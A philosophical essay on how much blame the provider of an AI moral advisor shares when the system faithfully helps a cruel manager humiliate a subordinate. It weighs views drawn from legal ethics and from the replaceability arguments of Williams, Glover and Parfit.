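# When an AI advisor serves a cruel user well: how much blame its provider shares

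## The advisor, the cruel user and the question of blame

An artificial moral advisor is a proposed AI system that tells a person what to do by that person's own moral standards. Philosophers took up the idea in the 2010s, partly as a less contentious alternative to drugs or genetic changes meant to make people morally better. Proponents hope it would help people with reasonably decent values, who often fail to live up to them through haste, ignorance or temptation, to fail less often. But the same system would also help someone with cruel values act on them. If somebody is harmed as a result, do the people who built and offered the advisor share the blame?

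In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017), the Oxford philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu describe one version in some detail. The user supplies values, goals and principles as criteria. A user who cannot state any can answer questions about what seems right in various situations, and the software derives rules from the answers. It then gathers facts, sorts them by their relevance to the criteria and picks the option that best meets the criteria. For example, someone who cares about animals and wants dinner gets the name of a restaurant whose meat does not come from intensive farms. The software can also rank the other options by how closely they meet the criteria. Every recommendation has the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this", so the same facts can yield different advice for users with different principles.

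The design borrows from the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and has no passions or stake in the matter. Firth's observer gives everybody the same verdict. Giubilini and Savulescu deliberately dropped that feature to respect each user's autonomy as a moral judge. To that extent, their advisor is a value-faithful advisor, meaning an AI system that advises a user on what to do according to the user's own values, whatever those are. Its provider is the organisation that designs, trains and offers it, together with the people who make those decisions.

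Under the heading of relativism, the two philosophers grant that the advisor would work equally well whether its criteria were those "of a saint or a psychopath". They also grant that it would not make people more moral if they lacked a basic commitment to being moral, and they think many people lack one. They propose adding moral filters, fixed limits on what the advisor will help with, but their examples (no advice about killing people or stealing) would still allow a good deal of ordinary cruelty.

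O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, note that people may expect such a system to bring a user's decisions into line with the user's core values, or to make those decisions morally better. Alignment with the user's values tends to improve decisions when those values are roughly sound, but when they are "completely misguided", successful alignment may bring what the chapter calls "moral worsening". The chapter says little more about users with misguided values because it is mostly about risks to people who mean well.

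### A manager and his subordinate

In a hypothetical case, a manager values dominance, enjoys humiliating one subordinate and does not regard this as a weakness. He describes his values truthfully to the advisor, asks how to live by them and acts on the answer, and the subordinate suffers more than she otherwise would have. He is the principal wrongdoer because he commits the wrong, though his actions need not be dramatic or even illegal.

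The case assumes that he enjoys humiliating her and that her humiliation is part of what he wants. If he wanted only dominance, humiliation would be one of several ways to get it, and a well-informed advisor might find a way for him to have all the deference he wants with less harm to her. Faithful advice could then make him less cruel.

Giubilini and Savulescu list three ways people fall short of their own standards: they process information badly, judge inconsistently, and fail to act on their judgements. In the manager's case, these failings seem to protect his subordinate from him.

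The manager, like anyone, misreads people, and she barely notices some of what he thinks will wound her. An advisor with better information would correct him, just as it would correct a shopper who picks eggs by the picture on the box. Some proposed forms of help go further. O'Neill and colleagues discuss training in affective perspective-taking, the skill of inferring what other people feel. They also report a proposal by Schaefer and Savulescu that better logic, better factual knowledge and more empathy would improve people's moral decisions whatever values they started with. The manager looks like a counterexample. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) distinguish the ability to imagine vividly what it is like to be someone else from concern about how that person feels. The manager could become very good at imagining what she feels and still not care about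 it.

Cruel people are also as inconsistent as everyone else. Sometimes the manager gets absorbed in a budget, or laughs at one of her jokes, and leaves her alone for a week. A value-faithful advisor would flag this as a lapse from his values. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, doubt that it would do this accurately. They argue from cognitive psychology that nobody has one stable set of moral values, and that because what people value shifts with the setting and with experience, a fixed record of it goes out of date. That may be worse for the subordinate than accurate tracking, because the advisor would be holding the manager to something he wrote in his worst month.

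Sometimes the manager sees her face fall and cannot go through with it. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest pairing the advisor with sensors that would warn users of emotional states that could distort their choices, such as the aggression that goes with low blood sugar. By the manager's criteria, pity is the emotion that distorts his choices, so the sensors would warn him about it.

It is unclear how much an advisor could help a user overcome hesitation. Liu and colleagues point out that the advisor gives its user no motive to follow its advice, so it may do little to help anyone with a weak will. They also review evidence that people accept recommendations that suit their existing beliefs and reject those that don't, and they suspect the advisor would decline into "self-reinforcing cheerleading". Both points are reasons to doubt that the advisor would morally improve its users. But they are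 little comfort to the subordinate, because the manager already wants to do what the advisor recommends and may need only a little encouragement.

Giubilini and Savulescu offer a more hopeful account of users like the manager. Advice that follows a person's principles to their conclusion can startle that person into revising them. In their example, the advisor tells a strict utilitarian to give half of their income to charity, and the utilitarian decides to give a third, or perhaps adopts a less demanding theory. The manager might also recoil if he saw in plain words what his values require. But by Giubilini and Savulescu's own account, such a change takes some prior commitment to being moral, and on this subject the manager has none.

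### When suffering is the aim

Helping someone do wrong more skilfully does not always increase the harm. A burglar wants the jewellery and gains nothing from terrifying the householder, who is a risk to him when frightened. With better information, he comes when the house is empty, breaks less and hurts nobody, whereas a clumsier burglar would have met the owner on the stairs. But skill may also let him burgle more houses, so the total harm could rise or fall, depending on whether the extra thefts outweigh the reduced harm in each.

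The manager's competence has little or no such offsetting effect. He is trying to cause suffering, so whatever makes him better at getting what he wants makes him better at causing it. There are marginal exceptions. If he wants only a fixed amount of suffering, good advice helps him cause it with less trouble to bystanders. If he also values his job, faithful advice will include some caution, which could soften what he does on any given day but could also let him carry on for years.

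Cruelty is the hard case because the damage is the user's purpose. A defender of value-faithful advice can answer most worries about misuse by saying that competence is broadly good and that well-informed people do less accidental damage. That is a decent answer for the burglar, but it doesn't apply to someone who intends the damage.

### An older quarrel about clever wrongdoers

Philosophers had argued over a larger version of this worry before anyone proposed the advisor. In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (the same Savulescu) wrote about drugs, implants and genetic changes that would raise people's cognitive powers. They reduced their case to five claims, which Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes before attacking them:

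1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, puts the means of mass killing within reach of small groups and even single people.
3. In a population as large as the world's, a few people are bound to want to use them.
4. Moral improvement on the scale needed to rule this out is not available and will not be soon.
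5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and faster progress adds to the badness, until effective means of moral enhancement arrive.

The bioethicist John Harris called the claim about harm and benefit "totally implausible". Persson and Savulescu had cited the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech within minutes. Harris responded with the examples of a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in December 2009 and the eradication of smallpox. He added that fools with powerful technology threaten everyone at least as much as villains do, and that if cognitive enhancement were put on hold, people would die every day from causes that quicker science might have prevented. He also argued that knowledge itself improves people morally, because prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct.

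Persson and Savulescu replied that Harris had counted rescues but overlooked how rarely anyone gets the chance to make one. Almost any driver could plough into a crowd today, but few people will ever be in a position to save as many. They compared a life to a house of cards, which falls if a single card goes and stands only if most of them stay. They denied ever calling for a halt to cognitive enhancement, because the search for moral enhancement may itself need faster science. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese use this dependence to argue against them, objecting that delaying cognitive enhancement would also delay the moral enhancement that Persson and Savulescu want.

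The manager has no weapon and only one victim, so the scale of that argument does not carry over to him, but the asymmetry between harming and helping probably does. A defender of the advisor, taking a cue from Harris, could point out that the subordinate is free to consult one too. But the manager needs only one opportunity to hurt her, while she has to protect her confidence, reputation and standing with colleagues all at once, so equally good advice for both would still seem to favour him.

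Harris's point about knowledge fits this case badly, because a racist may believe something false about the people he despises, but the manager need not be mistaken about anything. He knows that she is in pain, and that is why he does it. Carter and Gordon (2014), in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, object that cognitive and moral enhancement cannot be separated as neatly as Persson and Savulescu's argument assumes. This may well be right for a general improvement of the mind, since a person who reasons better may also reason better about ends. But a purely value-faithful advisor separates the two by design, since it takes the user's ends as given and improves everything else.

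Harris also prized the freedom to do wrong, which he described with Milton's phrase "free to fall". Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, answered that preventing harm to victims can justify some restrictions on freedom. This issue hardly arises with the manager, because a provider that declines to advise him leaves him as free as he was before the advisor existed.

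### Four meanings of "responsible"

Persson, Savulescu and Harris disagreed about what science should develop and in what order, a dispute one can settle without deciding who deserves blame when things go wrong. Liu and colleagues discuss the advisor itself, and write that the user, as final decision maker, has "all the power (and the responsibility)" to decide what to do with its advice. That claim is less conclusive than it sounds, because "responsible" covers at least four separate questions.

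The manager caused the harm. The provider also caused it, less directly, if the subordinate would have suffered less without the advice. O'Neill and colleagues stress that the designers' choices partly determine whatever guidance a user receives, however personal the system looks. But someone can cause harm and be completely innocent. For example, a colleague who mentions over lunch what upsets the subordinate may contribute more to the harm than any software.

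How much blame someone deserves depends on what they knew, chose and cared about. A provider that marketed its advisor to bullies would deserve some blame even if the manager ignored all the advice and the provider added nothing to the victim's suffering. The provider and the manager can both deserve a great deal of blame, because the provider's blame does not reduce the manager's.

Legal liability is a duty to compensate someone or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without blame. Many legal systems, for example, make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. People can also be to blame for humiliating someone at work, even though much of this humiliation breaks no law.

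Suppose an engineer joins the provider a year later and comes across the manager's conversations with the advisor. She caused none of the harm and deserves no blame for it, but she may still have to prevent more of it because she is in a position to.

Whether the provider shares the blame is a question about blameworthiness, the degree to which someone deserves moral blame. There are four main answers.

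- Only the user is to blame, because he chose the wrong freely and the provider did no more than answer his question.
- The provider answers only for the harm it adds to what the user would have done anyway.
- The provider is an accomplice, which means that by knowingly helping it becomes involved in the user's own wrong and deserves blame for that.
- The provider answers for the risk it creates when it offers such an advisor to everybody, whatever this particular manager goes on to do.

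## The view that only the user is to blame

Someone who blames only the manager can still think the provider is greedy or careless, and can still want better laws. Defenders of this view can argue that the manager freely chose to act on the advice, or that tools are neutral. The argument that is hardest to answer is that professionals serve lawful clients without judging them.

### The manager's free choice

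In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré discussed a man who throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a fire. Just as the fire is dying, someone else deliberately pours petrol on it and the forest burns down. Most people would say that the second person burned down the forest, although there would have been no fire without the cigarette. Hart and Honoré observed that when lawyers or anyone else trace a harm back through the events that led to it, they normally stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act.

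Anglo-American criminal law has a similar rule, the autonomy doctrine. In *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, Blomberg quotes the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams's statement of it. Under this doctrine, a later actor who is old enough, is of sound mind, knows what he is doing and is under no pressure from the earlier actor "replaces him as the responsible actor".

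The manager meets all these conditions. Nobody pressures him, he can close the program whenever he likes, and he is better informed than he would be on his own. If the advisor misled him about what would hurt his subordinate, his choice would be less informed and the provider would be more open to blame. The doctrine would therefore excuse the provider because its advice was good, even though good advice is what makes the manager dangerous.

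Hart and Honoré accepted that someone who persuades another person to do harm, or provides the opportunity, may still be responsible on other grounds even when that person chooses freely. Blomberg goes further and denies that the intervening choice in itself affects the first person's blame.

He argues from two cases, with characters loosely based on the television series *The Wire*. In the first, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots at him, knowing that the chance of killing him is 0.8. In the second, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer knows what sort of man Omar is and that the chance of Mouzone dying as a result is again 0.8. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does.

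In both cases, Stringer directly controls only a small movement, either bending a finger or moving his lips and tongue. According to Blomberg, he is to blame for the death because he acted wrongly, intending and foreseeing it, and it came about in roughly the way he intended. This holds whether he causes the death with a bullet or through another man's decision. So Stringer deserves equal blame for the killing in both cases, and Omar deserves full blame as well. The argument assumes that people can be to blame for results as well as choices, which some philosophers deny.

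Blomberg grants that people are often less predictable than bullets, but he thinks this matters only because it limits what Stringer can foresee. He also accepts that the autonomy doctrine may be good legal policy, since courts judge events afterward, with poor evidence of what anyone foresaw.

The argument seems right about Stringer, but it does not show that the provider is to blame. Stringer intends the death, whereas the provider has presumably never heard of the subordinate and does not want her humiliated. Blomberg suggests, without arguing at length, that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrong can be responsible for it but less than fully blameworthy. Stringer also gives Omar a motive, whereas the manager already has one and gets only a method from the AI advisor.

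If the provider is to blame, then, it must be for something short of intent. Blomberg's conditions for blame allow this, because a wrongful act can show indifference or lack of concern as well as ill will. A provider that serves every user's values alike could be indifferent to the victims or trying to respect its users. We can't tell which from the manager's free choice.

The software cannot take the blame in place of either of them. In *Blame It on the AI?*, Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues (2022) drew on Aristotle for four conditions of moral responsibility, including the ability to initiate an action and freedom from coercion. They concluded that artificial moral advisors cannot qualify as morally responsible agents and that people should not use them to offload responsibility. They also suggested that an advisor might increase human responsibility by giving its user moral knowledge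 of the circumstances. The manager, for example, could no longer claim that he had not realised how much a remark would hurt.

All of this supports blaming the manager, as the view that only the user is to blame does. But even if responsibility lies with humans and not the software, the people who designed the advisor may share it. They too acted without coercion and with some knowledge of what the advisor would do.

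### The advisor as a tool

A hardware shop sells the same hammer to a carpenter and a burglar, and hardly anyone blames the shop for the burglary. Providers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, claim a similar position. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that the providers' terms of service place responsibility for the output on users. They cite OpenAI's 2024 terms, which made users responsible for ensuring that the output broke no law.

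They think it would be absurd to hold only the users liable if a model systematically defamed a public figure when answering users' questions. They conclude that the provider must bear some legal responsibility.

The manager's case differs from this example because he has done something wrong and those users have not. The example also concerns liability rather than blame. But it suggests that a company cannot settle who is responsible by writing the answer into a contract. The subordinate never agreed to the terms, and a clause that tells users to obey the law would not prohibit cruelty that is lawful, as the manager's may be.

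The comparison with a tool therefore has to hold without support from the contract. Sadeddine and colleagues describe someone worried about a blood test. A search engine would direct this person to general pages about cholesterol, while a language model could use the actual results to offer an initial diagnosis and recommendations. Similarly, the manager's search might turn up general articles about office bullying, and he would have to work out which parts applied to his subordinate. The advisor can use his description of her to identify what she is most insecure about and recommend when to bring it up, whereas someone using a hammer has to make that kind of judgement himself.

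A defender could reply that a navigation app also tailors its help. It gives a burglar the fastest route to a particular house, and few people would blame its maker. The example does show that tailoring alone does not make a provider blameworthy. But the app needs only a destination, and the route is the same whatever the driver plans to do there. A value-faithful advisor cannot recommend anything until it has the user's aims, so the manager's purpose shapes all the advice he gets.

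Sadeddine and colleagues also point out that no human is directly involved in producing a model's answer, and that nobody can know in advance what it will be. This counts somewhat in the provider's favour, since no employee suggested a way to hurt this woman. But people at the provider decided that the advisor would take any user's values as its standard. They could have predicted that a cruel user would get advice of this kind, even if they could not have predicted the wording of the manager's advice.

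### The lawyer who does not screen

The provider might do better to admit that it gives advice and to defend giving it without moral screening. The American law professor Stephen Pepper made the best-known defence of this kind on behalf of lawyers. In *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role* (1986), he argued that a lawyer should help clients with whatever the law allows, without first deciding whether it is right. He thought this role morally good, and based his case on individual autonomy, equality and diversity.

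He argues that law is meant to widen people's choices, for example by letting them make contracts, leave property to their children or set up companies. It is good for people to live by their own decisions, but in a heavily regulated society they often need the law to do so, and most need a lawyer to use the law. If lawyers refused to help with lawful aims they disliked, some people would become second-class citizens.

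Pepper also worried about who would do the screening. Legislatures and courts have already decided what people may not do, and lawyers who added their own prohibitions would be ruling their clients' lives without having been elected. *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, a law student's defence of Pepper's position, reports that Pepper feared an oligarchy of lawyers. Pepper quoted a similar warning from the legal scholar Albert Alschuler that clients "would only have judges" if lawyers became as loyal to opponents and the public as to their own clients.

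In *A Rejoinder to Professors Kaufman and Luban*, Pepper (1986) gave the example of a client who is contemplating euthanasia and wants to understand the law. The client might want to know how much discretion prosecutors have, or that a jury can refuse to convict. Pepper asked why access to this knowledge should depend on the moral beliefs of whichever lawyer the client happens to consult, an arrangement he called "hit-or-miss moral screening".

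A provider could argue much the same about the manager, saying that legislators could have outlawed the humiliation of employees and mostly have not, so it is not a software company's place to do so. In some ways the argument works better for the provider than for lawyers. A client refused by one lawyer can try another, but a large provider's filter would apply to millions of people at once. If a few companies adopted similar filters, they would come closer to governing private life than lawyers ever have. The argument from equality also supports the provider, because a wealthy manager could pay a discreet consultant, and a filter would mostly restrict people who can't afford one. Pepper's complaint that screening is inconsistent is weaker here, since all of one provider's users would face the same filter.

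### Luban's objection

The philosopher David Luban replied to Pepper in the same symposium with *The Lysistratian Prerogative* (1986). He accepted that autonomy is valuable but denied that this makes it good to help people do whatever they autonomously choose. It may be good that the manager decides for himself how to treat his staff, but it does not follow that his decision to humiliate one of them is good, or that it is good to help him carry it out. Luban used armed robbery as an analogy and, expecting the objection that robbery is illegal, invited readers to substitute their own example of something immoral but lawful. The manager's humiliation of his employee would serve as such an example.

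Gillers (1999), in *Can a Good Lawyer Be a Bad Person*, asks why lawyers should be able to answer moral criticism by pointing out that their clients' goals are lawful if the clients themselves cannot. The manager would convince nobody by saying that humiliating his subordinate is legal, so a provider that gives the same defense needs to explain why it should be more convincing when the helper gives it.

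Luban's title refers to Aristophanes' comedy *Lysistrata*, in which the women of Greece refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men end a war. The women withhold their cooperation rather than pass a law. Luban thought that such refusals help restrain people from doing wrong. He added that people often abandon a scheme without giving it serious thought because they know others will refuse to cooperate.

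This is a fairly good description of the manager's situation before he had the advisor. To get good advice on humiliating his subordinate, he would have had to ask someone. A decent colleague would have been appalled and might have warned her. Knowing this, he probably would never have asked. The advisor removes this obstacle, which no law created, by giving him competent help without thinking less of him or telling anyone.

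Pepper disagreed with Luban about why the law leaves so many moral decisions to private individuals. In his rejoinder, Pepper took Luban to be saying that the main reason was the difficulty of defining and enforcing moral rules as law. Pepper thought this gave too little weight to freedom itself. Each explanation probably fits different conduct. Laws leave people free to choose their religion mainly because that choice should be theirs. But it is hard to believe that humiliation at work is often lawful because legislators thought managers should be free to enjoy it. A more likely reason is that a ban on cutting remarks would be very difficult to draft, and enforcing it would require officials to listen in on many meetings.

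A defender of Pepper can say that informal refusals have also done a lot of harm. A woman who wanted to leave her husband, or a believer who wanted to leave a strict sect, might once have found nobody respectable willing to help. Luban's obstacles protect people only when the people refusing have decent values. This is a serious reason to fear a provider that screens users on their whole way of life, but a weaker reason to fear one that declines to help humiliate a named person, because the provider can do that without judging the user's marriage or religion.

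### What the lawyers' own rule allows

Lawyers do not claim to be completely neutral. Rule 1.2(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, as Pepper quoted it in 1986, forbids a lawyer to counsel or assist a client in conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent, but allows the lawyer to discuss the legal consequences of anything the client proposes. The association's earlier code used "illegal" instead of "criminal", and Pepper noted that this wording might have covered advice on breaking a contract. A rival code from an association of trial lawyers forbade advice about the law when the lawyer knew the client wanted it for an unlawful purpose likely to cause death or serious physical injury.

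Critics can say that anyone who accepts these rules admits that a professional who knowingly helps with a wrong also does wrong. If so, the helper's blame seems unlikely to begin exactly where the criminal law does. Pepper's defenders can answer that the rules support their position, because a lawyer who refuses to help with a fraud applies a limit the public set through its legislature, while one who refuses to help with lawful unkindness imposes her own.

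The defenders are right that the rule fits Pepper's position, but it gives the subordinate very little protection. It would require a lawyer to refuse to help the manager forge expense claims in her name, but would let the lawyer tell him which meeting would make a harsh but truthful review most painful. A provider that copied the rule would treat his requests the same way.

Pepper offered a further safeguard, which he called moral dialogue. He wanted lawyers to share their moral opinions, because he thought a client would decide better with "a second moral voice" in the conversation. Pepper's lawyer could answer the manager's question and then tell him what she thought of it. A purely value-faithful advisor would not do this, since it criticises the manager only for falling short of his own standards. The provider therefore can't simply use Pepper's defence, which relied on moral dialogue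 to make neutrality humane.

The analogy also has a problem with access. Lawyers matter in Pepper's argument because people need them to use the law, which society has made for everyone. The manager loses no legal right if nobody will advise him on humiliating his subordinate. The provider's best reply is that AI advice may become as necessary as legal advice. Sadeddine and colleagues think language models may one day replace search engines as the main way to find information on the web, and a person without access to them could then be at a severe disadvantage. But a provider can refuse this request and still help the manager with other things, such as his tax return.

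Even lawyers have more choice over whom they serve than arguments about access to legal help suggest. Professor Vaughan, quoted in the trade publication Legal Futures, argues that the rule of law does not guarantee anyone a particular lawyer or firm. He says that large firms choose whether to act for companies that harm the environment, and he wonders how often they pass off the resulting profits as "the professional virtue of providing neutral legal advice". An AI provider has a similar financial motive to claim neutrality, because it may lose customers it refuses to help. That motive does not refute the argument for neutrality, but it is a reason to check whether the company would still accept the argument if neutrality cost it money.

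*Accountability, Conscience, and Dissent in the Legal Profession*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, rejects the idea that lawyers are not morally accountable for the clients they represent. In one of its examples, junior lawyers objected to representing the bank Credit Suisse but did not suggest that doing so would break any professional rule. Being morally accountable means owing other people an answer, which may be a good one. For example, a lawyer who defends a hated man against a criminal charge can say that nobody should face the state alone.

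Pepper's values may be a good defense for the provider when it serves many of the users whose morals its staff dislike. The defense is much weaker in the manager's case, because he needs the advice only to hurt someone. The provider might still say that he would have hurt her anyway.

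## The view that the provider answers only for the harm it adds

Suppose the manager would have humiliated his subordinate even without the advisor. A defender of the provider can concede that the advisor tailors its advice to the manager's purpose, and that a lawyer's neutrality doesn't excuse this, but still argue that blame depends on how much difference the advice made. On this view, the provider is responsible for the extra suffering its advice causes, but bears little or no blame for help the manager could have had anyway.

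On this view, the provider's blame depends on how much more the victim suffered because of its service, which is something she cares about. Blame comes in degrees, so the provider can be partly to blame without being as guilty as the manager. The view also doesn't blame everyone whose work the manager used. A business school taught him to write appraisals and a phone company carries his messages, but he could have studied or phoned elsewhere.

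The view also explains why people are lenient towards libraries and mapmakers. A burglar who plans his route on a street map could have walked the streets instead, and a manager who borrows a book on office politics could have bought a copy. People are less forgiving when the help is hard to find elsewhere. A locksmith who teaches the burglar to open a rare safe adds more than the mapmaker does, and he seems more to blame.

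Ordinary judgement may work partly like this. In *If not me, then who?*, the psychologists Wu and Gerstenberg built a model in which people judge someone's responsibility by how likely the outcome was to differ if someone else had taken that person's place. The model predicts that people hold someone more responsible the harder that person was to replace. People who judge this way could be judging badly.

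The amount of harm a helper adds can't be the whole reason for the leniency, though. If a remote valley had one library and no internet, a burglar might learn about locks there and have no other way to learn, so the library would add all the harm his new skill does. Few people would blame the librarian for lending a book to someone who gave no sign of wanting to rob anybody. A careful defender therefore holds that the added harm sets the most blame a helper can deserve, and that what the helper knew and cared about determines how much less it deserves. A provider that markets to bullies but adds no harm would then be to blame only for the marketing.

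### What counts as added

"He would have hurt her anyway" can mean that he would have managed by himself or that he would have found help elsewhere. The baseline covers both. It is the harm the users would have done without this advisor, using their own abilities and whatever other help was available. Added harm is actual harm minus baseline harm, and it has three parts:

- **More from existing wrongdoers.** The manager was already humiliating her, and with advice he does it more often or more painfully.
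- **Harm from newcomers.** Some people had the wish but lacked the nerve or the method, and would have done nothing without the advisor.
- **A deduction for replaceability.** Replaceability is the fact that someone else would have given the same help if this provider had not. Harm that would have happened with a rival's help belongs in the baseline, so it comes off the total of the other two parts.

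Many newcomers would probably be people whom Luban's informal refusals used to hold back.

The added harm can be negative. If good advice makes a burglar less destructive and he burgles no more houses than before, the provider bears no blame on this view.

### A million invented users

In an invented example, an advisor has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.5%, or 5,000, are cruel. Each cruel user commits 2 harmful acts a year without help and 3 with the advisor's help. If no other help is available, the baseline is 10,000 acts a year and the actual total is 15,000, so the added harm is 5,000 acts, a third of the total.

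Now suppose a rival offers a similar advisor that would have provided 80% of the extra help. Then 4,000 of the 5,000 extra acts would have happened anyway, so the baseline rises to 14,000 acts and the added harm falls to 1,000.

Finally, suppose that 500 of the other users had never done anything of the sort before, but commit 3 acts each once they have the advisor. Without it, all of them would have abstained, even with the rival available, so their 1,500 acts count in full.

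| Invented case | Actual acts | Baseline | Added harm | Added share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other help available | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 33% |
| Rival would supply 80% of the extra help | 15,000 | 14,000 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Same rival, plus 500 newcomers | 16,500 | 14,000 | 2,500 | 15% |

The newcomers commit about 9% of the harmful acts but account for 60% of the added harm, assuming they would otherwise have abstained. If they had been as ready as the others to use the rival, 80% of their acts would also have counted toward the baseline, and the added harm would have been 1,300 instead of 2,500.

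On this view, even a provider that knew exactly how many cruel users it had, and everything they did, couldn't work out its share of the blame without also knowing what they would have done if it had refused them. Its records don't show that. Researchers can measure how much an AI's help adds to what users can do in some settings, but a provider that argues its users would have got the same help elsewhere has an obvious interest in a high estimate of how much its rivals would have helped.

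Counting acts also leaves out severity. The manager may still humiliate his subordinate twice a year but do it more effectively, so that each act hurts more. A serious calculation would weight each act by the suffering it caused, though the subtraction would work the same way.

### George's job

The best-known test of the replaceability defence comes from Bernard Williams in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He imagined a chemist called George who cannot find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

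On the added-harm view, George can accept the job with a clear conscience. The zealous chemist would do more harm in his place, so George's added harm is negative. Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge acts by the happiness they produce, would have to tell George to accept, and that this would be the wrong answer. Many people believe that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does", and Williams thought utilitarianism could not account for this idea. He also thought that opposing these weapons might be central to George's life, and that it would attack George's integrity to demand that he set this opposition aside whenever other people's plans changed the calculation.

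A provider could borrow George's argument and say that it is better for cruel users to use its advisor than a worse company's. This may sometimes be true, for example if the provider has a few moral filters and its rival has none. But George's argument relies on the fact that he would slow the research down, and a provider that claims only that its rival would have given the same advice is not reducing the harm.

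Williams's argument from integrity is also weaker against a company than against George's older colleague. It protects people who object to what others ask them to do, and a provider that has never minded serving cruel users betrays no commitment by serving them. That leaves the simpler idea that people are especially responsible for their own actions. On this view, the manager is responsible for the humiliation and the provider for the advice. But this doesn't establish how serious it is to give advice that changes nothing.

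### Glover's scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed the same excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His examples were a scientist who works on chemical weapons and Britain's sale of arms to South Africa. He pointed out that somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or as the overseer of a gas chamber. If the excuse works for the scientist, it is hard to find a wrong it would not cover. Yet Glover judged decisions mainly by their consequences, and he found the excuse difficult to refute.

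Glover distinguished this view from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch. Before the next raid they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and no villager would notice the loss of one. The bandits believe that none of them has harmed anyone, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover answered with a principle of divisibility, which holds that if a hundred such acts together do noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it. The added-harm view can accept this principle and count an advisor that makes each of 10,000 humiliations slightly worse as adding 10,000 small harms.

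The principle does not help with the scientist, because someone else would do his share of the work if he refused. Glover looked instead to side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, while other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. His refusal may also slightly discredit weapons research among his colleagues, whereas a disappointed applicant would only complain about the job market. If he accepts and deliberately works slowly, the pretence may spread to the rest of his life. But Glover conceded that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still do best to take the job.

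A leading AI company is much less obscure. Glover observed that it could matter a great deal if somebody like Bertrand Russell broke ranks. A large provider that publicly refused to help people humiliate others would attract similar attention, and rivals might copy it. Glover also described spirals, in which each person's behaviour encourages more of the same, as when people stop buying a currency because others have stopped. Similarly, every provider that serves cruel users may make it easier for the next one to do so. The 80% in the invented example would then depend partly on what this provider did, so the provider could not work out the figure just from what its rivals currently offer.

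### Two gunmen and one death

The chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains one of the clearest arguments for counting only the difference each person makes. Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can supply the weight to lift them out. Five people are willing to go, but one of them could instead save ten other people by himself. If the rescuers share the credit equally, he gets credit for saving twenty people by joining and only ten by leaving, so he should join, but then ten people die needlessly. Parfit concluded that an act benefits or harms people only if it leaves them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been.

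Parfit then tested this with an imagined murder. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Philosophers call such a death overdetermined. The man would still have died if only one of them had fired, so by Parfit's test neither harms him. To avoid the conclusion that neither acts wrongly, Parfit added that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it does none by itself.

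If a group counted as the killers whenever the victim would have lived had all its members acted differently, almost anyone could be included. Someone killed by X and Y would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest such group, which leaves Astaire out.

Parfit also described a case in which making no difference is a good excuse. X has tricked a man into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only by killing the man at once and painlessly. Parfit thought Y should do it, because the man is no worse off and another person lives. A provider can make the same argument only if helping the manager is necessary for some greater good. It usually isn't necessary, since the provider can help its other users without telling the manager how to hurt his subordinate.

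### When every provider makes the same plea

Suppose two providers each serve half of the 5,000 cruel users in the earlier example, who commit 5,000 extra acts in total. If either provider refused, the other would supply 80% of the extra help. Each provider's advice leads to 2,500 extra acts, but 2,000 of those would have happened even if it had refused, so each adds 500. On the added-harm view, the two providers together answer for 1,000 acts, and nobody at either company is to blame for the other 4,000, even though none of the 5,000 would have happened if both had refused.

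On this view, if two providers both helped a user and either could have fully replaced the other, neither added to the harm, and nobody at either is to blame for that help. A company makes a similar argument when it defends its advice as public information, as OpenAI has done, except that public sources replace the rival provider.

Parfit's group principle closes this gap by holding that both providers act wrongly, because they are the smallest group that would have prevented those 4,000 acts by refusing. In a related case, a thousand torturers each press a button that makes the pain of a thousand victims imperceptibly worse. Parfit said that each torturer acts wrongly if he knows these facts and believes that enough of the others will take part. A provider that defends itself by saying it is replaceable has more or less admitted to knowing that enough others in its market will take part.

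Four years later, Parfit withdrew the principle. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough unpublished draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that the gunmen together act wrongly but neither gunman does individually, if wrongness means failing to do what would have been best given all the facts.

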